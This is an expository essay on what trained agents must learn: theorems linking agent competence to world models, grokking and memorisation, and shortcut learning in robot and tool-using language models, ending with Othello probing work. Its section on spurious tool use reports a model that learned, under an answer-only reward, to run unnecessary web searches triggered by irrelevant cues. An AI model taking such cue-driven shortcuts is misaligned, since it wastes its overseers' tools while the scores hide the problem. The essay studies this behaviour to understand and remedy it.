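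A simple goal is to reach certain states or take certain actions *now*, at the *next* step or *eventually*. A larger goal can be a sequence of simple goals, or several such sequences joined by "or". The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either fix a machine, which takes a fixed series of actions and results, or find an engineer and report the fault. To do this well, the robot has to judge which option is more likely to work.

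The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. It has failure rate δ if, for every goal of depth n or less,

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × (the best probability that any policy could achieve).

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, then δ = 0.1 requires success at least 45 per cent of the time. Richens and colleagues proved that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

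|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

An observer can recover an agent's model of its world by offering it a choice and seeing what it does. Suppose a door sticks, so that a push opens it with probability 0.3. The agent can achieve its goal in two ways. It can press a red button and then push the door ten times with *at most* k openings, or press a blue button and then push it ten times with *more than* k openings. It must choose a button at the first step. At k = 2, the chance of two openings or fewer is 0.38, so it should press blue. At k = 3, the chance of three or fewer is 0.65, so it should press red. If a perfect agent switches from blue to red between k = 2 and k = 3, an observer who knows nothing about the door can infer that a push opens it with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36.

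An imperfect agent can press the wrong button only when the two buttons' chances of success are fairly close. Pressing red at k = 2 would give it at most a 0.38 chance of success when 0.62 was available, a failure rate of 38 per cent. So any agent with δ below 0.38 must switch at the same place as a perfect one.

With m attempts, the goal has a depth of 2m + 1, one for the button and two for each attempt. More attempts allow finer distinctions between probabilities. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives these guarantees:

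| Depth of goals, n | Attempts at the transition | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.07 |
| 1001 | 500 | 0.02 |

An agent thus needs an accurate model to be good at very long sequences, though a rough one may be enough for short sequences. Greater depth can also make up for a high failure rate. An agent only a tenth as successful as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) still gives the same guarantee of 0.07 if it keeps up that rate to a depth of 901. For small δ and large n, the error shrinks faster than it does in the formula, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

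None of this depends on how developers built or trained the agent. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without internal representations. Many later systems have learned to act without any explicit model. Richens and colleagues take their theorem to show that such a system must still acquire the information in a world model to become good at a wide range of long tasks.

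They also asked whether short goals would be enough. A *myopic* agent succeeds only at goals it must achieve with its next step. Their second theorem shows that the behavior of even an optimal myopic agent places no limits on any transition probability. The agent only needs to know which action gives the best chance of reaching each set of states. In an environment where every action has the same effects, any choice is optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects. We can learn from the agent's choices that one action is at least as good as another for some purpose, but not how likely any outcome is.

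An agent that copes with interventions has to know more than an agent that achieves many goals in a fixed environment. If two parts of the environment always change at the same moment, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing whether one causes the other. But it needs to know this if somebody might interfere with one of them.

Richens and colleagues tested the recovery method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount, and then queried them with a simplified version of the method. With goals of depth 10, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.066 for those trained on 10,000. With goals of depth 100, the errors were 0.156 and 0.032, and greater depths reduced them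 little further. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about δ, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate when the agents did well on average.

The researchers had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment was still a fair test of the recovery method, because the method used only the agents' choices. But the experiment could not show that an agent not built to learn a model would acquire one.

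### Agents that gamble, forget or have weak spots

The 2025 theorem covers agents that never choose at random, always see the state they are in, and keep their failure rate within the same limit on every goal. Three papers from 2026 relax these conditions.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents to choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons would have at least half the best possible chance of success, whatever it knew about the door. Below that limit the proof still works, but the guarantee is weaker. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of depth 101, the largest possible error rises from 0.07 to about 0.12.

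Cifuentes also reduced the range of goals the agent must be good at. Richens and colleagues' either-or goals combine many sequences, since three openings in ten pushes can come in 120 orders. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences: the agent presses red and the door opens r times in a row, or it presses blue and the door stays shut s times in a row. An optimal agent presses red if P^r is greater than (1 − P)^s. If it prefers one failure to one opening, but prefers one opening to two failures in a row, P must lie between 0.38 and 0.5. For agents that don't choose at random, the error falls roughly as (log n)/n, which is faster than in the original theorem.

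The same paper extends the result to agents that cannot see which state they are in, but the conclusion looks too strong. Even if every state looks identical, the theorem still implies that a successful agent knows the transition probabilities. Cifuentes explains that after pressing a button, the agent can do as well as possible by moving at random, because it will eventually make enough attempts and nothing penalises delay. It needs to know the probability only to choose the button, and it might achieve the goal without ever finding out that it had. The goals also refer to true states that the agent never sees. If they referred only to what it could observe, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for delay might also make the theorem false.

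Nayebi deals with hidden states more naturally, by asking what an agent must be able to predict about its future observations. Each task is a bet on whether a certain event will follow a certain series of actions. An agent with low average regret must rarely choose the wrong side when one side is clearly more likely. As with the note about rain, bets at even odds show only whether a probability is above or below one half, and finding the probability itself requires bets at many different odds.

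An agent also needs memory to make these bets well. Suppose two corridors look the same, but one leads to a room that has food three times out of four and the other to a room that has food one time in four. An agent in one of the corridors has to bet on whether it will find food, and its only clue is a turn it took earlier. If it has forgotten the turn, it must bet the same way in both corridors. Its average chance of winning is then 50 per cent instead of 75, a third less than the best possible. Nayebi's memory theorem generalises this to show that an agent with low enough regret cannot have the same memory state for two histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

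If the right bets depend on some lasting condition, such as whether the season is rich or lean, the agent must track that condition too. Nayebi compares the variables that do this to emotions, because they influence behaviour across many tasks, but does not claim that the agent feels anything. Another consequence is that two agents with almost no regret on the same bets, and no unnecessary distinctions in memory, must have equivalent memories, even if they encode them differently.

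For environments that the agent can see fully, Nayebi replaces the requirement to do well on every goal with a requirement to do well on average. If δ̄ is the average regret over all the either-or goals, and m is the number of attempts, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

t/√m + δ̄/c, plus a term of order 1/m.

The values of t and c depend on how uneven a bet must be to count as informative in the proof. One suitable choice gives t ≈ 1.73 and c ≈ 0.67, so with δ̄ = 0.02 and 1,000 attempts the bound is a little over 0.08. Because c is always less than 1, the bound never falls below δ̄, no matter how deep the goals are. An agent with a good average might know nothing about some part of its environment, and longer goals elsewhere would not reveal that.

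Even a complete set of transition probabilities doesn't always determine what would have happened under a different action. Suppose that half of patients recover with a certain drug and half recover without it. The drug might make no difference to anyone, or it might cure half the patients and prevent the other half from recovering. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so they don't determine whether a particular patient who took the drug would have recovered without it. Nayebi proves that success on these goals does not in general determine the answers to such counterfactual questions. This matters for understanding because explaining an event often involves knowing what would have happened otherwise.

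In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent stays within one failure rate δ across all goals. They prove that if a suboptimal agent chooses its actions deterministically, from the current state and goal alone, then for any δ below 1 its failure rate will exceed δ on some sufficiently deep goal. Small shortfalls can build up. An agent that is 99 per cent as likely as the best agent to succeed at one step will be only 37 per cent as likely to succeed at a hundred repetitions of it. The 2025 theorem still holds for any fixed depth n, but one cannot assume that an imperfect agent of this kind will keep the same δ as n grows without limit.

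Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent does well on those goals, the error for that transition is at most

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the new bound gives 0.04 at n = 101, while the 2025 formula gives 0.07. At n = 1001, the new bound gives 0.03, which is worse than the 2025 formula's 0.02, because the part that depends on δ doesn't shrink as n grows. The new bound is most useful for agents that are nearly perfect at fairly short goals.

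In a maze with 625 states, the researchers first identified the transitions that an agent had modelled well. When they placed a key and a door at such transitions, the agent consistently fetched the key and opened the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions where its model had failed the check, it often got stuck in loops. But researchers can check an agent's model of a transition only if they already know the transition's true probability or have a good estimate of it.

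That outside information is needed because, as Lu and colleagues proved, if an agent performs badly on a set of goals, it is possible to construct a false world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. If a driver always takes the left-hand road to town, although the right-hand road is faster, an observer who sees only the driver's choices and assumes that the driver is competent will conclude that the left-hand road is faster. The theorems avoid this mistake only because they assume that the agent does succeed, and somebody has to check that assumption against the real world.

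Richens and colleagues point out that an observer could instead assume that the agent acts consistently on its own model, whether or not that model is right. The same queries then recover what the agent believes about the world. They would reveal the driver's mistaken belief about the roads.

### From the theorems to trained systems

The theorems apply to every possible system, including the lookup tables that, as noted earlier, could succeed at almost any finite task. The two points are compatible because a table that listed a good first action for each either-or goal would contain the transition probabilities in the sense that matters here, since anyone could work them out from its entries. The theorems therefore make a very strong claim about what tasks need, but they require very little for a system to count as having a world model.

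Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan or for anything else. In the recovery method, the observer chooses the questions, compares the answers and does the arithmetic. An agent could answer each question correctly without combining the answers. To find out whether it combines them, researchers have to look inside it, as they have done with networks trained only to predict. The theorems also assume that the agent pursues whatever goal it receives, which is a separate matter from what it knows.

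The tasks in these proofs do not score the agent's world model directly, because the reward for an either-or goal depends only on whether the agent achieves it. But a goal about how often a door will open in ten pushes comes very close to testing whether the agent knows the probability. Nayebi describes such goals as bets, and remarks that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. An accurate world model would be more surprising if it came from ordinary tasks, such as fetching things or writing programs. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would probably also be sufficient, but leave identifying them to future work.

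Training covers only a sample of the tasks on which a theorem requires success. Nayebi's version fits this situation best because it requires only a good average, but a good average can hide failures in rare cases, just as a good score on random sums can hide failures on long carries. An agent could do very well on random goals and still have a poor model of a part of its environment that it rarely visits.

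Even an agent that meets all the conditions of the 2025 theorem can miss rare events. Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of causing a certain accident. For δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the guaranteed error is about 0.015, larger than the probability itself, so the recovered model could put the chance of an accident at zero. There is about a 60 per cent chance that the accident will never happen in 50 attempts. An agent that treated it as impossible would therefore press the same button as one that knew the true risk, for every value of k. The two agents would eventually choose differently if the goals were deep enough. But the theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible accidents, the rare events that developers would most want an agent to know about.

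The theorems give stronger support for inferring failure from the lack of a model than for inferring a model from success. If a system's choices show that it has no accurate model of some transition, it cannot be reliably good at all the long tasks that depend on that transition. Richens and colleagues conclude that training an agent to handle a wide range of tasks in the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of that world. If the environment is too complex or unpredictable for anyone to learn such a model in advance, an agent will have to keep learning as it acts.

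Whether a successful agent would use a single model for many purposes depends partly on how much it would otherwise have to store. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 50 attempts per goal, it has about 100,000 either-or goals of the kind Richens and colleagues use. An agent could store a separate answer to each goal, or it could store the 2,000 probabilities and a way of calculating the answers from them. The theorems apply equally to both kinds of agent, so they cannot be used to predict which one training would produce.

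## Why learners settle on a general procedure or on a shortcut

A complete table of the sums of two ten-digit numbers has 10^20 entries, whereas the rules for carrying take up a few lines. But, as with Block's list of conversations, a table can be much shorter if it only has to cover the training cases. A network may also learn a *shortcut*, a rule that scores well only because of an accidental regularity in those cases. All of these solutions can get the same training score, so which one the network learns must depend on something else.

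### How much a network can store

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on sequences of random tokens to measure how much the models could store. Random sequences contain no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only if it has stored them. The better its predictions, the fewer bits are needed to encode the sequences using the model, and the researchers counted this reduction as the amount stored. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision did not go into storage. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work.

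Storing the sum of two ten-digit numbers takes about 34 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a table of the sums for every pair would need nearly 10^21 parameters, a billion times as many as a trillion-parameter model has. But a network with ten million parameters, like those that Quirke and colleagues trained, could store about a million sums. If it were trained repeatedly on the same half a million problems, it could answer every one correctly from memory, without adding.

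Levesque argues that a partial table of this kind would be useless. If a book listed 10^20 of the 10^200 possible sums of twenty numbers, a randomly chosen sum would almost certainly be missing from it. This is a good argument if the person using the book gets new questions every time, but it fails if the same questions keep coming back. In training, the developers decide whether questions repeat.

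Large language models are trained on far more text than they could store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which take up about 7 terabytes. By their measure, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Even if the text could be compressed to a tenth of its size, it would still be about two hundred times larger than the model's capacity.

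A learner can also combine storage with calculation. People who add by the school method have memorised the sums of single digits. Levesque notes that a two-by-two table is enough for adding binary numbers, and that someone with a device storing all 10^20 sums of two ten-digit numbers could use it to add twenty such numbers. He counts this as real addition, in base ten billion, because the procedure would extend to longer lists.

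When Morris and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, the models stored details of individual passages until they were full. With larger datasets, they stored less about each passage and got better at predicting new text. The researchers suggest that a model without room for every example has to save space by using what the examples have in common. Lack of room cannot be the whole explanation, though, because some networks move on from stored answers even when they have room to spare.

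### From stored answers to a procedure

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case. It used arithmetic modulo 97, in which the count returns to 0 after 96. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. A small transformer was trained on half of the 9,312 possible divisions. Every number was written as an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols didn't show even which numbers were next to each other.

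The network got almost all the practice divisions right within 1,000 training steps. It showed very little success on the half it hadn't practiced until about step 100,000, and became nearly perfect on them only after almost a million steps. Power and colleagues called this delayed success "grokking". Storing the practice answers would take about 31,000 bits, and at 3.6 bits per parameter the network could store more than forty times that.

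Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network of this kind learns. Their one-layer network learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the possible sums. It converts each number into an angle, as on a clock face with 113 steps. To add 100 and 20, it combines a turn of 100 steps with a turn of 20 steps. This makes one full circle plus 7 steps, so the answer is 7.

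In symbols, the network uses waves with frequencies w = 2πk/113 for a few whole numbers k. It finds the combined angle with the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a matching one for the sine. It then gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. One slow wave would be a poor guide, because with k = 1 the wrong answer 8 would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. The network adds together five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which all peak together only at the right answer. When the researchers deleted any one of the five from the network's output, it did much worse. When they deleted everything else, its loss fell by 70 per cent.

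The researchers could then follow the procedure through training. If the network still gets the practice sums right with its five waves removed, it must be relying on stored answers. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network only stored answers. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it depended increasingly on the waves, while its loss on new sums hardly changed. Then the stored answers faded, and by about pass 14,000 the network could do new sums almost perfectly. The stored answers had been interfering with the procedure, so for thousands of passes a test on new sums would have missed a capacity that was largely in place.

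### Why the procedure replaces the stored answers

Nanda and colleagues' network gave up its stored answers only with the penalty on large parameters mentioned earlier, called *weight decay*, or some similar restraint. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, offer a theory of why. With weight decay, training lowers

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2)‖θ‖²

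where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gets every practice answer right can still reduce its prediction loss by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger parameters. Training therefore favours whichever mechanism produces more confidence for the same size of parameters. Varma and colleagues call that mechanism more *efficient*.

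Every new practice case adds another answer to store, whereas a general procedure already handles it. Storing answers is therefore more efficient for very small datasets and less efficient for very large ones, and the two are equally efficient at a critical dataset size in between. The delay before a network generalizes arises because it learns to store answers faster than it learns the procedure. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues found no delay when both were equally quick to learn, and no general solution when the procedure was less efficient than storing answers.

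The researchers used the theory to make a new prediction, that near the critical size a network can end up with a mixture of the two mechanisms. They then found such networks, one of which levelled off at 83 per cent accuracy on new cases.

Weight decay can't be the full explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. They found that weight decay more than halved the data a network needed compared with most other techniques, but that random noise in training also helped. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic. They attribute it to a difference in how training loss and test loss depend on the overall size of the parameters.

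Later work shows that knowing a network will learn modular addition is not enough to predict which procedure it will use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that simpler networks without the transformer's attention mechanism use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the clock, far more than a transformer uses, and that changing the training settings also changes the mechanism. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the waves to a "lottery ticket" effect, in which the network's random starting values give some features an advantage.

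Sometimes a network learns no general procedure. Power and colleagues' networks never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 in the time allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of all cases. Yet they learned an operation that divides when y is odd and subtracts when y is even, which looks no simpler on paper. A formula that people can write briefly may still be hard for a network to find. Similarly, a network can predict planetary orbits without learning the law of gravity behind them.

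### A race between two kinds of learning

In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on modular division to see how size affects the outcome. Some small networks generalised at once, even though they had more than enough room to store the practice set. Networks therefore do not always begin by storing answers when they have room to do so.

They explain this by which of the two kinds of learning is faster. For each size of network, they measured how many passes through the data it took to learn division well enough to handle new cases, and how many it took to memorise an equally large set of random answers that followed no rule. Larger networks were faster at both, but their advantage was much greater at memorising. Small networks therefore found the rule first, while large ones memorised first and found the rule later.

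How long memorising takes depends mainly on f, the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Song and Ye's measurements roughly follow

passes needed ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f)

so a dataset that fills a tenth of the capacity takes about 37 passes to memorise, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. A network can have enough room to store everything and still find the rule first, because storing becomes so slow as the space runs out.

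Across ten versions of the task, the network size at which the two speeds were equal closely tracked the size at which networks began to memorise first (a rank correlation of 0.988), although the observed size was usually about 32 per cent smaller than predicted. Because the dataset grows with the modulus, the fitted curves also implied that no size of network would reliably memorise first above a modulus of about 168. This boundary was only approximate, as there were five exceptions at moduli of 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. Song and Ye had to recalibrate the prediction whenever they changed the training settings, so nobody can yet apply it to a large language model.

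### How many different tasks

A network can also memorise whole tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied *in-context learning*, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. Each task had a hidden list of eight weights. Each example consisted of eight numbers and a target, which was the weighted sum of those numbers plus random noise. After seeing up to fifteen examples, the model had to predict the target for the next eight numbers.

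The researchers drew M lists of weights at random and used only these in training. This gave the model two good strategies. It could memorise the M lists, check which of them fitted the examples and average those. Or it could use *ridge regression*, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights from the examples alone:

w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X holds the examples' numbers, y their targets, and σ² is the variance of the noise.

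The difference shows up on a new task. In a version with a single weight, training might use only the weights 1 and 3. If a new example has x = 2 and y = 10, the first strategy settles on 3, the closest weight used in training. With the paper's noise level (σ² = 0.25), ridge regression gives 20/4.25, or about 4.7, which is much closer to 5, the weight that fits the example exactly.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved as if it had memorised them and did badly on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, it moved towards ridge regression, which works for tasks it has never seen. The effect of adding more training examples from the same tasks reversed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that threshold, more examples brought the model closer to the memorising strategy, while above it they brought the model closer to ridge regression.

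For any finite set of training tasks, memorising gives the lowest possible training loss, so the score did not favour the general method here. Models above the threshold did slightly worse than they could have done by memorising. The network probably had enough room to store the tasks. Judging by its dimensions, it had about 1.6 million parameters, which at 3.6 bits each could hold 32,768 lists of eight weights with some 20 bits per weight. But memorising also requires comparing the examples with every stored list, which may be much harder to learn than one formula.

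In the regression experiment, stronger weight decay lowered the threshold, while adding or widening layers raised it. Varma and colleagues had predicted that the strength of weight decay would not affect their critical dataset size. The two results are compatible if weight decay plays a different role in each setting. In modular arithmetic, memorising and the general procedure can both fit the training data, so only their relative efficiency matters. In the regression experiment, memorising predicts the training data better, so weight decay has to be strong enough to outweigh that advantage.

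### When a general procedure fades

A network can also lose a general procedure. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned to handle new cases and continued training them on fewer examples than the critical size. The procedure still gave the right answer to every remaining example, but storing so few answers was now more efficient. The networks went back to stored answers and their accuracy on new cases collapsed, which the researchers call "ungrokking". This differs from the common kind of forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while training on something new, because the researchers had only removed examples.

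Raventós and colleagues found that a model could move toward a general method and then away from it without any change in the data. They trained a smaller model, whose threshold was about 2,900 tasks. With 1,024 tasks or fewer, its predictions first became more like those of ridge regression, then less like them as it learned the particular tasks. Quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubled the training time before this reversal. Stopping early would have produced a more general model than training to the end.

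The effect of longer training depends on the data. Power and colleagues' network took nearly a million steps to learn a general procedure, whereas a model trained on too few tasks becomes less general if training continues. A developer could not tell which was happening from the training score alone, because it keeps improving or stays near perfect in both cases.

### When a shortcut wins

Unlike a stored answer, which covers only one case, a shortcut covers every training case with one rule. That rule may be simpler than the intended one, so using a small network or penalizing large parameters gives little protection against shortcuts.

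*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) defines shortcuts for robots that follow written instructions. Let T be the task in the instruction, U the visual information the robot needs for the task (such as where a cup is), Z a visual cue unrelated to the task, and A the robot's action. The intended policy, π(A | U, T), chooses actions from the scene and the instruction. A shortcut policy, π(A | U, Z), uses the cue in place of the instruction. If every training example of a task contains the same cue, and no other task has that cue, then T can be inferred from Z and the two policies can behave identically. To tell them apart, the researchers pair the instruction for one task with the cue from another.

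In one experiment, a robot had to put a cup on the left or right target. During training, the cup was always purple when it belonged on the left and green when on the right. In a second version, the purple-cup demonstrations also had a blue towel in the background. The researchers compared SmolVLA, a small robot-control model, with SmolVLA-V1, a variant built on a different pretrained vision-and-language model.

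| Model and cue | Success with training pairs | Success with crossed pairs | Followed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, cup colour | 95% | 77.5% | 0% |
| SmolVLA-V1, cup colour | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| SmolVLA, colour and towel | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% |
| SmolVLA-V1, colour and towel | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Each row describes one trained robot tested on 40 crossed trials, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the difference between the last two rows is hard to attribute to chance. Both robots were perfect under training conditions, but with crossed pairs, one followed the instruction nearly half the time and the other never did. Machine-learning researchers call this *underspecification*, meaning that the data and the score don't determine which of several very different systems training will produce. It can also affect goals. For example, a game-playing agent may learn to run to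 the place where the coin has always been instead of to the coin.

Models took the shortcut more often when the cue was the towel, perhaps because a whole background is easier to detect than the colour of one cup. The starting model also mattered, and a larger model was not always more resistant. In a simulated test in which each task had its own camera angle, SmolVLA never followed the cue, while a much larger model, π0, did so 99 per cent of the time. A vision-and-language model's results on general benchmarks did not predict how resistant the robot would be either. In the models that Gerigk and colleagues examined, visual information pushed the action towards the cue in the early layers, and the models differed in how far the instruction corrected this later.

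A model that does not follow the cue can still fail to learn a procedure that works when the pairs change. In another simulation, SmolVLA succeeded 98 per cent of the time with the training pairs. With crossed pairs, it never followed the cue, which was the shortcut the researchers were looking for, but it completed only 5 per cent of the tasks.

### Shortcuts that leave the answer right

A learner can also keep a shortcut because it rarely makes the final result wrong. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to use web search and a Python interpreter. Half of its 1,000 training questions were factual, where search helps, and half were mathematical, where Python helps. The reward depended only on the final answer. In each experiment, they attached an irrelevant cue to all the questions of one kind, such as a made-up web-index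 label on the factual ones.

They then put the label on maths problems. On a set of school-level problems, the model searched the web 40.1 per cent of the time with the label and 0.9 per cent without it. Its accuracy was almost the same, at 83.0 and 84.4 per cent, because it could usually ignore what it found, so a test that scored only answers would barely have detected the searching. Training had not discouraged the habit, because the label had appeared only on questions where searching was useful. Some other cues did more damage. An instruction about how to format the answer lowered accuracy on the same problems from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent.

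Programming cues on the maths questions had little or no such effect on the use of Python. Yang and colleagues think this is because the model improved greatly at the factual questions during training but barely improved at the maths, so it had no reliable habit for the cue to trigger. A second experiment suggests that the meaning of the cue also matters. When they put programming cues on the factual questions, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. It is plausible that more competent models are more prone to shortcuts, but the evidence here comes from one task that the model learned and one that it didn't, with a single training run for each cue.

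### What designers can change

The most direct remedy is to break the link between the cue and the task. Yang and colleagues varied how often the formatting instruction accompanied questions that called for search. At rates of 100, 90 and 80 per cent, the instruction raised unnecessary searches on hard maths problems by 21.7, 12.1 and 11.7 points. At 70, 60 and 50 per cent, the increases were 0.0, 1.4 and 2.1 points. If that pattern holds elsewhere, designers need only enough exceptions to make the cue unreliable, not perfectly balanced data. However, the study had one run at each level, so the sharp drop between 80 and 70 per cent could be partly luck.

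Collecting more data may not supply the exceptions. Suppose 10,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features vary at random from one demonstration to the next. With ten demonstrations of two tasks, about twenty of these features would distinguish the two tasks perfectly by chance. With 200 demonstrations, almost certainly none would. But if a team films one task every morning and the other every afternoon, the daylight will distinguish the tasks however many demonstrations they film. They would do better to film both tasks at both times of day.

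Widening the range of tasks discourages memorising in the same way. Above Raventós and colleagues' threshold for task variety, a model trained on a finite set of tasks could do new ones of the same kind, with eight weights and the same sort of noise. A different kind of problem might need a different method, and the experiment did not test whether the model would find it. Larger models may also need more variety, since they had a higher threshold and memorised faster.

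Designers who can't change the data can still change what is penalised in training. Yang and colleagues had another language model judge whether each use of a tool was necessary, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary use. This almost eliminated the cue's effect on maths problems. But those problems never require searching, so a model that had stopped searching altogether could have produced the same results.

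Gerigk and colleagues used a method called *task scrubbing*. During training, a small extra network is trained to identify the robot's task from the visual signals, and the training program adjusts the robot's visual system to make this difficult. The instruction then becomes the more dependable source of information about the task. On the real robot, SmolVLA-V1's success with crossed pairs rose from 0 to 100 per cent in the version with the towel. In simulation, the method failed in one of three runs with a larger model, π0.5, and lowered that model's average success on the training pairs from 66 to 45 per cent. The researchers could still read the cue from the visual signals after scrubbing.

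Both remedies depend on someone having found the problem. Yang and colleagues had to know that tool use was worth judging. Gerigk and colleagues set the strength of their method partly by looking at results on the crossed pairs, which they could construct only because they knew the cue. A designer who suspects that a policy relies on the background can vary it, but a regularity that nobody has noticed may be present in both the training and test data. A policy that relies on that regularity will then score perfectly on both sets and fail only on cases where the regularity does not hold.

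## What models trained only to predict have been found to learn

Ordinary text contains many regularities that a model can use without understanding the subject, such as which words usually follow others. People who expect prediction to produce understanding think that past some point, a model can only improve by learning what produced the text. This is hard to check on ordinary text because nobody has a full description of what produced it. Researchers have therefore trained networks on records of small worlds with known rules, such as a board game or a set of planetary orbits, and compared what the networks learned with those rules.

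### The detective novel and the octopus

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known argument for prediction in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia (transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). In his example, a model has read a detective novel up to the last page, where the detective names the criminal. To predict that name, the model has to use the clues. Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a network that compresses text well enough learns some representation of the process that produced it. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he added that this process includes people's thoughts and feelings, so a good enough predictor might even guess what someone wiser than anyone in its data would do.

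The argument is strongest as a claim about where the remaining loss comes from. If the novel has ten equally likely suspects, a model that has learned only their names gives the right one a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.3. A model that solves the case with 90 per cent confidence has a loss of 0.1, and learning more grammar cannot produce that reduction. But the name is one word in a novel of perhaps 100,000, so solving the case lowers the average loss by only about 0.00002 per word. Training may achieve such a small gain very late, if at all. A model might also predict the name without solving the case, because it remembers the book or has learned that the culprit is usually the least likely suspect.

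Sutskever had some suggestive evidence. An early OpenAI network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. Models trained only on text also rated red as more similar to orange than to blue.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system trained only on form (the words themselves) "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined meaning as the relation between a form and what someone intends to communicate with it. The training data contain only the form, so more data of the same kind would not help.

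The blog post *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs* summarises their illustration. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. Then the other speaker reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and cannot work out a useful answer.

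Whether a network can take communicative intent into account depends partly on definitions, as does Searle's claim about consciousness. But experiments can test whether a network that sees only a record can learn to represent the thing recorded.

### A board inferred from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore gives the position of every disc but not its current colour, and one has to replay the game to work that out.

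In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million such lists of legal but otherwise random moves. Each of the 60 playable squares was represented by an arbitrary symbol, and nothing in the data indicated that there was a board or which squares were neighbours. On new games, the next move the network rated most likely was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate was also low, at 0.02 per cent on games it had not been trained on.

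The researchers then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. They used a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a given fact from another model's internal activity, to tell whether each square was black, white or empty. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the activity, got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong. A slightly more complex probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about 25 per cent wrong on an untrained network, so its low error on the trained network depended mostly on what that network had learned.

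Even if a probe can accurately read the state of the board from the network, the network might not use that information to choose its moves. The information could be a side effect, much as a barometer's needle predicts rain although moving the needle does not cause it.

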